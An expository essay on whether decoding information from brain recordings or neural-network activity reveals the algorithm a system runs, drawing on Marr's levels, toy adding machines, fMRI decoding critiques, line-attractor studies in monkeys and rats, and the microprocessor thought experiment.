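# Whether decoded representations reveal the algorithm a system runs

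## What decoding shows and what an algorithm is

Neural decoding is the practice of using activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network to predict some property of its input or task. A neuroscientist might record from a few hundred neurons while a monkey looks at photographs, then fit a decoder that predicts from the recordings whether the monkey is looking at a face or a car. A machine-learning researcher might feed sentences to a language model and fit a decoder that predicts a word's part of speech from the numbers in one of the model's layers. If the decoder does well on cases that weren't used to fit it, the system's internal state carries information about the property. Whether this also shows how the system does its job depends on further evidence and on what one means by "how".

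*Activity* means the momentary values of a system's internal units, such as the firing of neurons or the numbers in the layers of an artificial network. A *decoder* is a procedure that researchers fit to predict a property of the input or task from that activity. A *probe* is a decoder for an artificial network.

Most decoders are linear. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of telling a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. The decoder multiplies each measured response rᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the products, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, and returns "cat" or "dog" depending on whether the total passes a threshold. The researcher picks the weights that give the best accuracy on a training set and then tests them on new data. If the new data are fresh measurements of the responses to the same two pictures, the decoder should succeed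 almost anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because two different pictures produce two different patterns of response there. Success on pictures of other cats and dogs is harder to achieve, and is evidence that the measured region separates the two categories.

A linear decoder is restricted to weighted sums, so it can miss information that is present in a more complicated format. When it succeeds, it gives a clue to the format, because a single neuron can do roughly what a linear decoder does. A downstream neuron with enough of the right connections could then read off the property directly. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit". Successful decoding does not show that any neuron actually reads it off, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that decoding reveals the products of brain computation and not the process.

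### Marr's three levels

The standard account of what "the process" would be comes from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1982) held that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register.

The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, nor does paying for them in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions define addition. The middle level is a representation for the inputs and outputs, and an algorithm for getting from one to the other. For example, the representation could be Arabic numerals, and the algorithm could be to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical realisation, which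 may differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil and a cash register adds with transistors.

The middle level thus has two parts, representation and algorithm, and decoding bears directly only on the first. Marr defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of two. Multiplication is manageable in either but very awkward in Roman numerals. The choice of representation therefore affects which algorithms are practical, but it rarely determines a single one. Marr points out that several algorithms can often do the same job with the same representation, and that one may be faster while another is more tolerant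 of small errors in the data.

An algorithm, as meant here, is a step-by-step procedure made up of intermediate quantities and, for each one, a rule that yields it from earlier ones. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a formal account of what it takes for a physical system to implement an algorithm. They begin by imagining that we could record and alter brain activity without limit, and ask what work would remain before anyone could explain thought. Like Marr, they answer that much would remain, because the recordings do not come labelled with the quantities and rules of an algorithm.

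### From "decodable" to "represented", and from there to an algorithm

Discussions of decoding often conflate two inferences. The first is that activity represents a property because a decoder can recover the property from it. The second is that the system processes the property by a particular algorithm because its activity represents that property. Either inference can fail without the other failing, and they need different evidence.

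Part of the trouble is the word "representation". *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes how neuroscientists generally use it to mean a systematic relationship between features of the world and the activity of neurons. In machine learning the word is often used even more loosely, for any internal state of a network. On either usage, almost anything decodable counts as represented, but we learn little from this about the algorithm, because a state can be systematically related to something without that relationship affecting what the system does.

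The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out a more demanding notion, which has three conditions:

- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activity on a particular input to be wrong about the property.

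Harding's toy example shows why one would want all three. Suppose that BERT, a language model from 2018, is judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For that to explain the error, something inside the model must carry information about parts of speech, later layers must use it, and it must have been wrong in this case. On her account, an incorrect representation leads the later part of the system to treat the input as though it had a property it lacks. Usually, though not always, the system then does worse at its task.

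A successful decoder establishes only the information condition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates what is missing with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Nobody navigating by the map uses the information about the ink, so on Yetman's view the map represents the streets and not the ink. Critics of brain decoding have made much the same point about neural recordings. Many researchers, including Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Representation biases*, have adopted a working compromise. They count activity as a representation if they can reliably decode the expected content from it and if altering it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

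These accounts differ in detail. Harding offers her conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. Yetman proposes four conditions as jointly sufficient, including that the state play a causal role in the mechanisms behind the behaviour. None of the four is a separate condition about misrepresentation. Here, a representation is activity that carries information about something, that the system uses for that information, and that can misrepresent it.

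Even if all of this holds, it does not establish which algorithm the system runs. A traveller who lines up a map with a compass and follows it will reliably arrive. Yetman observes that one who holds the same map upside down and obeys only half the turns will just as reliably get lost. The two travellers use the same representation but follow different procedures, and their behaviour reveals the difference. It is harder to tell two procedures apart when they use the same representations and also produce the same behaviour.

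### Processing changes the format

There is also a more general reason why the information at a given stage cannot reveal what the stage does. Let X be the stimulus and H the activity at some stage of processing. The mutual information I(X; H) is the uncertainty about X to begin with, minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows H. It is zero when the two are independent. Now let the next stage compute some function g of H. The data processing inequality states that

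I(X; g(H)) ≤ I(X; H).

Anyone who has H can compute g(H), so H and g(H) together provide exactly as much information about X as H alone. Together they also provide at least as much as g(H) alone, so g(H) cannot provide more information about X than H does. The result also holds if g includes random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to X.

The inequality assumes that the later stage receives information about X only through H. Brain regions do not form simple chains. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that about a third of all possible pairwise connections between areas exist in the primate visual hierarchy. A region can therefore hold information that the region "before" it lacked, if that information arrived by another path. But if H stands for the whole sensory input, the bound applies to every later stage, and none of them can hold information about the stimulus that the input lacked.

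Processing can change the format of information. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, illustrate this with faces. About a million ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the brain, so one can treat each glimpse as a point in a space of a million dimensions. All the views of one person's face form a curved surface in that space, and all the views of another's form a second surface. The two surfaces lie against each other like crumpled sheets of paper without crossing, so the retina's activity already determines which of the two people is in view, but no weighted sum of the cells' responses will separate them. In the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, simple linear decoders can recover an object's category. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe the processing between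 the retina and this area as reformatting, since it cannot create the information. They also wrote that the algorithm behind it remained little understood. Knowing that the surfaces start out tangled and end up flat and separate rules out some accounts of the stages in between, but many different sequences of operations would flatten them.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) observe that two different sentences will practically never produce identical activity in the language model BERT, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from the activity. The activity therefore holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever the network has learned. A perfect probe would provide information only about the language, not the network. They suggest that researchers instead study how easy the information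 is to extract.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives one way to make that precise. It starts with a family V of predictors, representing what a limited reader can do. L(Y) is the smallest average prediction error, measured as log loss, that any predictor in V achieves on a property Y without seeing the activity H. L(Y | H) is the smallest error that any of them achieves after seeing H. The usable information is the difference, L(Y) − L(Y | H). If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a certain kind, it is, up to a scale factor, the share of variance that a linear regression explains. The data processing inequality no longer holds for a limited reader. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, but such a reader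 can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message.

On this view, linear decoding measures what information is available to a linear decoder. A rise in linear decodability from one stage to the next is good evidence that the transformation between them (the rule by which one state produces the next) has made the format more suitable for linear decoding, but it does not identify the rule. The family of predictors that the researcher chose also may not resemble what the next stage can compute. A very powerful decoder could recover faces from the retina, but only by performing most of the computation that the visual system performs.

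### Two machines that add

Suppose two machines add pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. Each has four cells for the digits of the addends and three for the digits of the sum, and every cell holds a value from 0 to 9. Given 47 and 38, both return 85.

The column machine adds the units, 7 + 8 = 15, writes down the 5, puts a 1 in a separate carry cell, and adds the tens and the carry, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The table machine stores 10,000 answers, one for each ordered pair of addends, and copies out the one for (47, 38).

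A decoder can recover the addends and the sum from either machine without error. In both machines, the addends also meet all three of Harding's conditions: their cells carry the information, the machine uses it to produce the answer, and it can be wrong. For example, if a sticky key leaves a 9 where the operator pressed 7, both machines will return 87, which is the correct sum of the stored numbers but not of the numbers the operator meant to add. So the step from "decodable" to "represented" is sound here for both machines, but their algorithms still differ.

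One might hope to settle the matter by decoding the carry, since only the column algorithm has one. This fails. Call the units digits of the addends u₁ and u₂, the units digit of the sum u₃, and the carry c. Then u₁ + u₂ = 10c + u₃, and so

c = (u₁ + u₂ − u₃) / 10.

That is a weighted sum of three cells, and the table machine has all three. A linear decoder will recover the carry perfectly from the machine's cells, although nothing in the machine computes a carry.

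Other observations, such as timing, provide better evidence of the algorithm. If the column machine spends an extra step on each carry, it will take longer to add 47 + 38 than 42 + 36, whereas a table machine that goes straight to the right entry will take the same time for both. Timing is only a hint, though, because an engineer could build a column machine that always waits for the slowest case, or a table machine that searches its entries from the top.

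Faults are more informative. Corrupting one entry in the table makes the machine get one of the 10,000 problems wrong. Even 38 + 47 still comes out right, because it has its own entry. Corrupting the column machine's rule for a 7 over an 8 in the units column makes it get 100 problems wrong. If its carry cell is stuck at 0, its answers are ten too low on exactly the 4,500 problems that need a carry. Testing new problems also helps. If the table holds only sums that someone once entered, the machine will fail on all the others, however easy they are.

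The most direct evidence comes from an *intervention*, which means setting part of a system's activity from outside and observing what follows. The problem 42 + 36 needs no carry, and both machines return 78. If we write a 1 into the column machine's carry cell after the units step, it returns 88. No cell in the table machine behaves like this. We can change the carry that the decoder reads from the table machine only by changing a digit of the addends or of the sum. Changing 42 to 46 does produce a carry on paper, but the machine then returns 82, which is just the correct answer to 46 + 36.

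Suppose next that someone fits the table machine with a lamp that lights whenever the units digits add up to ten or more. The lamp's state encodes the carry, so any decoder will find the carry there, and the lamp meets the information condition. But switching the lamp on or off by hand doesn't change the answer, so the lamp fails the condition of use.

Disputes about language models involve a similar contrast. Yetman asks whether their behaviour depends at least partly on processing representations, or entirely on memorisation and a probabilistic kind of table look-up. The adding machines suggest a slightly different distinction, based on whether a system represents intermediate quantities, because those quantities and the rules that connect them make one algorithm different from another. The table machine does represent its addends by Harding's conditions, but it has no representation of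 anything between the addends and the sum.

Even then, the answer depends on the level of detail. The intervention on the carry cell supports the claim that the column machine adds units and tens separately and passes a carry between them, but it doesn't show how the machine gets 15 from 7 and 8. The machine may well look up single-digit sums in its own table of 100 entries.

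## Decoding from brain recordings

Much of the debate about brain decoding concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity. A scan divides the brain into boxes called voxels, typically more than 2 mm on each side, so each voxel's value reflects the combined activity of a huge number of neurons.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the method with an imaginary experiment in which people look at two gratings, or striped patterns, that tilt in different directions. The researchers first pick a region to analyse, here the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. If the region contains 200 voxels, each viewing of a grating produces 200 numbers, which define a point in a 200-dimensional space. The researchers then use a linear classifier,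 meaning a linear decoder that returns a category, to look for a flat boundary that separates the points for one grating from the points for the other.

With 200 weights to adjust, the classifier could easily fit noise in the data, so the researchers hold some data back for testing. If they scanned a volunteer in ten separate runs, they can fit the classifier to nine of them and count how often it correctly labels the viewings in the tenth. They repeat this until each run has been used as the test, then average the ten scores. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An average reliably above that means the region's activity carries information about the tilt.

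Decoding gained support partly because it found information that older analyses had missed by averaging activity across a region. Suppose one picture evokes responses of 3 and 1 in two voxels, and another evokes 1 and 3. The average is 2 both times, so it hides the difference between the patterns. By comparing averages, researchers had identified a "fusiform face area", which some took to be a specialised module for faces. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in 2001 Haxby and colleagues excluded this area from their analysis and could still detect information about faces in the visual cortex around it. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* describes a similar problem in memory research, where averaging over everything people remembered during an experiment had hidden differences between remembered items that decoding then revealed.

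Decoding also had a statistical advantage. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that many older tests assume a particular noise distribution and can give false positives if that assumption is wrong. A decoder built on a wrong assumption will usually just do worse on held-out data, so it is more likely to miss a real effect than to report a false one.

### The decoder's dictum

A successful classifier shows that information is present. Ritchie and colleagues argue that neuroscientists often go further and rely on what they call the "decoder's dictum": if one can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence of what those patterns represent. They quote individual experiments and reviews by the method's pioneers to show that neuroscientists do reason this way.

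Some researchers infer that when a linear classifier can decode information from brain activity, the information must be in a format that the brain can use. They reason that if the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, some procedure must be able to read it out, and that a linear classifier can stand in for the brain's own readout because it does roughly what a single neuron can do. They already distrust nonlinear classifiers, on the grounds that these can extract features that no downstream neuron could.

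Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "greedy" as well, because they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. The best example is orientation in V1, where neurons with similar preferred orientations sit together in columns. The columns are about 2 mm across in humans, so a voxel is too coarse to resolve them, yet classifiers recover the orientation of a grating from V1 very well. One explanation is that each voxel happens to contain slightly more columns of one preference than another. Others are that V1's map of the visual field has large-scale biases, or that the classifier picks up responses to the edges of the stimulus. V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum gives the right answer here, even though the classifier may not be using signals from the columns.

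Decoding accuracy is misleading for motion. Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ encode direction, whereas fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. A failure to decode can also mislead. In macaques, neurons in the anterior "face patches" strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity from fMRI scans of those patches.

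Part of the difficulty in interpreting decoding results comes from scanners, because decoding accuracy depends on how voxels happen to sample the neurons as well as on what the neurons encode. Electrodes that record single neurons avoid this problem, but their recordings still don't settle whether the brain uses the decoded information.

### Linking patterns to behaviour

Researchers can look for evidence that the brain uses decodable information by comparing trials on which people answer correctly with trials on which they answer incorrectly. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, did this while people sorted shapes into categories. They found category information in both the retinotopic cortex, which contains maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects. The pattern was stronger on correct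 trials than on incorrect ones in the lateral occipital cortex, but not in the retinotopic cortex. They concluded that only some decodable patterns contribute to performance.

This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, might weaken the pattern and separately cause the mistake. The answer also depends on which aspect of behaviour researchers measure. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* compared activity with people's judgements of shape similarity, and found a match in a different part of the lateral occipital cortex from where Williams and colleagues had found their link to performance.

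Ritchie and colleagues think that predicting behaviour from a region's activity is not enough to show that the brain directly reads the information decoded there. In one experiment, activity in V1 predicted whether people were experiencing a visual illusion. They think V1 influenced later stages, which in turn determined what people reported. More generally, information held in a format that nothing reads directly will still correlate with behaviour if some later region converts it into a usable form.

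To fix this, they propose linking behaviour to the structure of the activity through a psychological model. Psychologists have long described stimuli as points in a space where similar things lie close together, and have used distances in that space to predict choices and reaction times. Researchers can test whether distances between activity patterns also predict this behaviour. For instance, a standard theory of perceptual decisions implies that people should respond faster when the evidence lies further from the boundary between two categories. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues measured how far each object's activity pattern lay from a classifier's boundary, and found that people categorised objects faster when the patterns were further from it.

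The repair is an improvement because it requires both the content and the format of the decoded information to fit the behaviour. But a region that merely received a copy of the activity that guides the response would also pass this test, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that these results don't settle what is represented. Even a perfect match wouldn't show which algorithm produces the behaviour. Someone might classify an animal by comparing it with an average dog and an average cat, by comparing it with many remembered dogs and cats, or by checking which side of a boundary it falls on. Psychologists have models of all three procedures, and each uses distances in such a space.

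### Features that predict without being there

Researchers can also work in the other direction, using an *encoding model* to predict brain activity from features of the stimulus. To identify what someone is looking at, they predict the activity for each candidate stimulus and pick the one whose prediction is closest to the recording. Even when this works for stimuli that the researchers didn't use to fit the model, it doesn't by itself show that the brain encodes those features.

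A simulation shows why this doesn't follow. The stimuli are the numbers from 0 to 99,999, and an imaginary brain region stores each one in binary, with one digit in each of 17 voxels. The researcher instead describes each number by its five decimal digits, and uses 90% of the numbers to fit a linear regression that predicts each voxel from those digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, the researcher ranks the true patterns of all 10,000 by how close they are to the predicted pattern. On average, the correct pattern is closer than about 70% of the candidates, compared with 50% by chance.

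This imaginary brain contains no decimal digits. The model succeeds because the decimal and binary codes are systematically related. For example, the leading binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so the first decimal digit predicts it well. The model's score below 100% is a warning sign, because the simulation has no noise and the right features could have reached 100%. In a real experiment, noise lowers the best achievable score, so researchers have to estimate that maximum before they can tell how much a model is missing. They can also compare sets of features from rival theories, though the best-scoring set may still only correlate well with the true code.

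Even a perfect score would not single out one set of features. Suppose that a voxel's response is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, for two features f₁ and f₂. The same response is equal to

½(w₁ + w₂)(f₁ + f₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(f₁ − f₂),

so a model built on the sum and the difference of the features fits exactly as well. Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss this as the "feature fallacy". They note that assumptions about which weights are likely, which researchers usually need in order to fit large models, reduce the ambiguity without removing it.

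Kriegeskorte and Douglas give further reasons for not treating a decoder as a model of what the brain does. In research on the senses, a decoder works from brain activity back to the stimulus, which is the reverse of the brain's own processing. The most successful decoders are also linear, so they can't capture the complex nonlinear processing that researchers want to explain. A decoder that predicts the person's response does run in the same direction as the brain, so it can serve as an abstract model of how the brain gets from activity to response, but such decoders are rare.

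A decoder's weights are also a poor guide to which voxels carry information about the stimulus. Suppose one voxel measures signal plus noise and its neighbour measures only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to a voxel with no information about the stimulus. A map of the weights would wrongly highlight that voxel.

In their view, decoding is useful for testing whether a region contains particular information in a particular format. Researchers can test a decoder on new pictures, or they can fit it to activity recorded while people see objects and test it on activity recorded while they imagine them. In *Task context impacts visual object processing differentially across the cortex*, Harel, Kravitz and Baker scanned people looking at identical objects during six different tasks. The activity patterns distinguished the objects within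 any one task, but did so less well when the task changed. This result constrains theories because it counts against the idea that the patterns reflect only an object's physical properties, but it doesn't show how the brain combines the object with the task.

### From recordings to a candidate mechanism

To study that kind of question, neuroscientists record how activity changes over time and look for rules that would produce the changes. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to switch between two decision rules. The monkeys watched a patch of coloured, moving dots for three-quarters of a second and answered with an eye movement. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, so the same dots could require opposite answers. Monkey A completed 163,187 trials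 over 80 sessions, and monkey F completed 123,550 over 60.

The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select eye movements. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 "multi-unit" signals, which combine the activity of several nearby neurons. They recorded most of these in separate sessions. Individual neurons typically responded to a mixture of motion, colour, rule and upcoming choice, so the researchers treated the whole population's activity as a point moving through a space and used regression to find a direction in that space for each of the four variables.

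In the recordings from monkey A, strong motion that the animal was supposed to ignore moved prefrontal activity further along the motion direction than relevant motion of medium strength did, but it had almost no effect on the choice. This is evidence against the obvious explanation of the monkeys' flexibility, that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Reading a position along the motion direction is a form of linear decoding, so here a decoder recovers evidence that the animal is successfully ignoring.

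The team also rejected two other explanations: that the rule changes the direction in which motion evidence pushes the activity, and that it changes the direction that corresponds to a choice. Both directions stayed nearly the same under the two rules. The motion results were similar in monkey F, but its colour signals were ambiguous, so the researchers could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour.

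To find a mechanism that would fit the recordings, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, in which units feed back to one another, on a version of the task. The network received motion, colour and the current rule as inputs, and had to output +1 or −1. They did not specify how it should ignore the irrelevant input. Its activity resembled the monkeys' in most of the respects they had measured, although the motion and colour signals persisted in the network, whereas in the monkeys they faded before the dots disappeared.

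The team could inspect the whole network, which they could not do with the monkeys' brains. They found that the network stored the evidence along a *line attractor*, a row of states that are each stable when no new evidence arrives. The position along the line represents the evidence so far. A pulse of evidence pushes the activity off the line, and it then settles back, usually at a new position.

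A simplified version with two coordinates shows how this can select evidence. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it. A pulse adds a to x and b to y. As y then decays to zero, the network's internal connections convert it into a further movement of kb along the line. The lasting effect of the pulse is

a + kb.

A pulse's net effect on the total is the dot product of an input vector (a, b), which describes the pulse, and a *selection vector* (1, k), which describes how the network settles. If a = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 0.5, the pulse moves the total by 1. If the other rule changes k to −0.5, the same pulse first moves the activity by 0.5, but the settling then returns the total to where it started. In the trained network, the irrelevant pulse likewise reached the line, and the network's own dynamics then undid its effect.

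This is a transformation, and decoding alone would not have identified it. But the evidence for it comes from the artificial network. Concluding that the monkeys' brains use it too depends on their activity being similar to the network's, and on other mechanisms not producing the same similarity.

### Three mechanisms and a way to separate them

It turns out that other mechanisms do produce it. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, observed that a + kb can differ between the two rules for three reasons, because any of the three numbers can change. In general, if s is the selection vector and i the input vector, the difference in a pulse's effect when it is relevant and when it is irrelevant is

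Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī,

where Δ means the difference between the two rules and a bar means the average over them. The second term is *selection vector modulation*, a change in the network's own dynamics. The first is a change in the input, which one can split into a part along the line (*direct input modulation*) and a part at right angles to it (*indirect input modulation*).

In the simplified network, these correspond to changing k, a and b:

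| | a | b | k | Position just after the pulse | Position after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant pulse | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Irrelevant: selection vector modulation | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Irrelevant: indirect input modulation | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Irrelevant: direct input modulation | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

All three ignore the irrelevant pulse in the end. Pagan and colleagues proved that any network that solves the task must use some mixture of the three, provided that it stores evidence on a line attractor with the same direction under both rules and that a linear approximation holds nearby. They then trained 1,000 networks and found that most relied mainly on selection vector modulation, as the earlier network had. But they could also build networks by hand with any mixture, and the trajectories of these networks resembled the animals' activity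 just as closely. Training had mostly produced a narrow subset of the possible solutions, so finding a mechanism in a trained network is weak evidence that a brain uses it. Pagan and colleagues also found that the mathematical approximation used in 2013 could not have detected any change in the earlier network's inputs.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found the same ambiguity when they fitted models directly to recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex. A mechanism that changed the internal dynamics with the rule performed as well as one that made subtle changes to the inputs.

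Timing could help narrow down the mechanisms in the table. Direct input modulation makes a difference immediately after the pulse, whereas the other two take time. Pagan and colleagues therefore gave rats a task with brief, precisely timed pulses of evidence. After a cue, each rat heard clicks at random moments for 1.3 seconds, about 40 a second. Each click was a 5-millisecond tone from the left or the right, at a low or a high pitch. Under one rule, the rat had to turn towards the side with more clicks. Under the other, it had to turn right if most of the clicks were high and left if most were low.

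The team recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats over 199 sessions. For each rat, they estimated how a single click moved the activity along the choice direction over time, and subtracted the response when the click was irrelevant from the response when it was relevant. This difference sometimes appeared at once and sometimes grew gradually. All the rats performed well, but the pattern varied a great deal between them and could differ between location and pitch in the same rat. An average over all seven might therefore have described a mechanism that none of them used.

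The theory also predicts how clicks affect behaviour. If selection is slow, a click that comes just before the rat commits to a choice should count about equally whether it is relevant or not, because there is no time for the difference to develop. If selection is immediate, late clicks should show as large a difference as early ones. The researchers measured the neural effect using clicks from the first half of the sound and the behavioural effect using clicks from the second half, so that chance fluctuations in the same clicks couldn't produce a match. The two measures had a correlation of −0.73, in the direction the theory had predicted. The correlation is negative because a neural difference that grows after the click corresponds to a behavioural difference that shrinks towards the end of the sound. The strength of the relationship is uncertain because there were only 14 data points,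 two from each rat.

This is much closer to evidence about an algorithm than decoding accuracy is, because it concerns how a quantity changes after an input. It still can't distinguish two of the three mechanisms, because changing k and changing b have the same effect along the line at both moments, as the table shows. Pagan and colleagues say they can't yet tell changed dynamics from changed inputs in general. Very fast internal dynamics could also look like direct input modulation, although the smooth variation between rats makes this less likely for most of them. As a next step, the researchers suggest recording many neurons at once and fitting models that estimate the selection vector itself.

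### Recording only some of the neurons

That remedy has its own difficulty, because the models would have data only from the neurons that the electrodes or microscopes pick up. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) show in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that a recurrent network trained to reproduce recordings from only part of a circuit can end up with a different mechanism from the circuit's. This is a problem for researchers who then analyse the network as a substitute for the circuit. A workshop version, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, notes that researchers can now record up to tens of thousands of neurons at once, but that these are still a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. Mante and colleagues' network is a slightly different case, since they trained it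 on the task and not on the recordings.

A small hypothetical circuit shows how a good fit can mislead. It has a chain of 20 neurons and one more neuron, the counter, that receives input from all of them. Each pulse of evidence activates the first neuron in the chain, which activates the second one step later, and so on. Each chain neuron falls silent as soon as it passes the signal on. The counter's activity is the number of chain neurons that were active one step before. In a trial of 15 steps, no pulse reaches the end of the chain, so the counter's activity equals the number of pulses so far, apart from a short delay.

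Suppose the researchers record only the counter. If y(t) is its activity and u(t) is 1 whenever a pulse arrives, allowing for the delay, then

y(t + 1) = y(t) + u(t)

fits the data perfectly. According to this model the neuron sustains its own activity and adds each new pulse to the total, which makes it a line attractor. The real circuit has no attractor of that kind. The counter stores nothing, and every signal disappears within about 20 steps.

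McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this kind of ambiguity is normal when researchers fit flexible models to rich observational data. Many incompatible mechanisms imply almost the same relationships within the range of the data, so accurate prediction is not enough to identify one. In the example, that range is the length of the trial. A 30-step trial would expose the error, because the circuit would start to lose the earliest pulses. Silencing the counter for one step would expose it sooner, because the fitted model would lose its total permanently, while the real neuron would recover it from the chain one step later.

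## Analyses tested on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can't check a mechanism inferred from brain recordings against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a device that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. This chip ran early home computers such as the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a computer could simulate the state of each one.

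Jonas and Kording simulated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour, and each switch of a transistor from off to on as a neuron firing.

They also knew that a successful analysis would recover at least part of the processor's hierarchy of operations and components. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might make the arithmetic unit add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the processor. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors.

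None of the analyses explained how the chip works. An algorithm that groups transistors by their connections sorted part of the chip into several "types". Some of these matched real roles, such as holding a value from one tick of the clock to the next, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as a visual neuron's might. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness, and that the relationship probably came from differences between stages of the game. Activity averaged over parts of the chip showed rhythms like those of real brains, but these were by-products of the computation.

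They then damaged the chip by forcing each transistor on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 200 each stopped two games and 186 each stopped only one. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Faults revealed much more about the two adding machines described earlier, because one could see exactly which sums came out wrong, whereas here the only measurement was whether a picture appeared. Jonas and Kording think the damage would have been more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was executing.

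Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also indicated communication between two instruction-decoding circuits that work independently, and in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

In the analysis closest to decoding, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 known signals. Some components closely tracked the clock, and another tracked the signal that sets whether the processor reads from memory or writes to it. The processor does use both signals, but these findings don't reveal what it does with the numbers it reads. The results were this limited even though the researchers chose six components because that number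 gave the most interpretable results.

### Is a chip a fair test?

In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that a chip and a brain are completely different types of computer, so it is unsurprising that they need different methods. He pointed out that engineers can reverse-engineer a chip with a logic analyser, a method that would fail completely on a brain.

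Jonas and Kording accept that the chip differs from a brain in many ways. Neurons work in parallel on a much larger scale and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is deterministic, has few modules, and allows complete recordings. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* adds that vertebrate brains contain redundant neurons, so a circuit can keep producing the same output after losing some of them. In the circuit that generates breathing, for example, one would expect Granger causality to indicate connections between neurons that are not connected.

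Sejnowski's objection limits what we can conclude from the experiment. A method could fail on a chip because it relies on something true only of brains, such as neighbouring neurons having related jobs. But the experiment still shows that complete data and a correct decoding result don't guarantee an understanding of the computation.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial networks as a closer substitute for the brain. These networks learn their tasks, and their units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, but researchers can record and alter everything inside them. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm such a network has learned. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. She suggests judging a method by whether its explanations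 correctly predict the results of new experiments.

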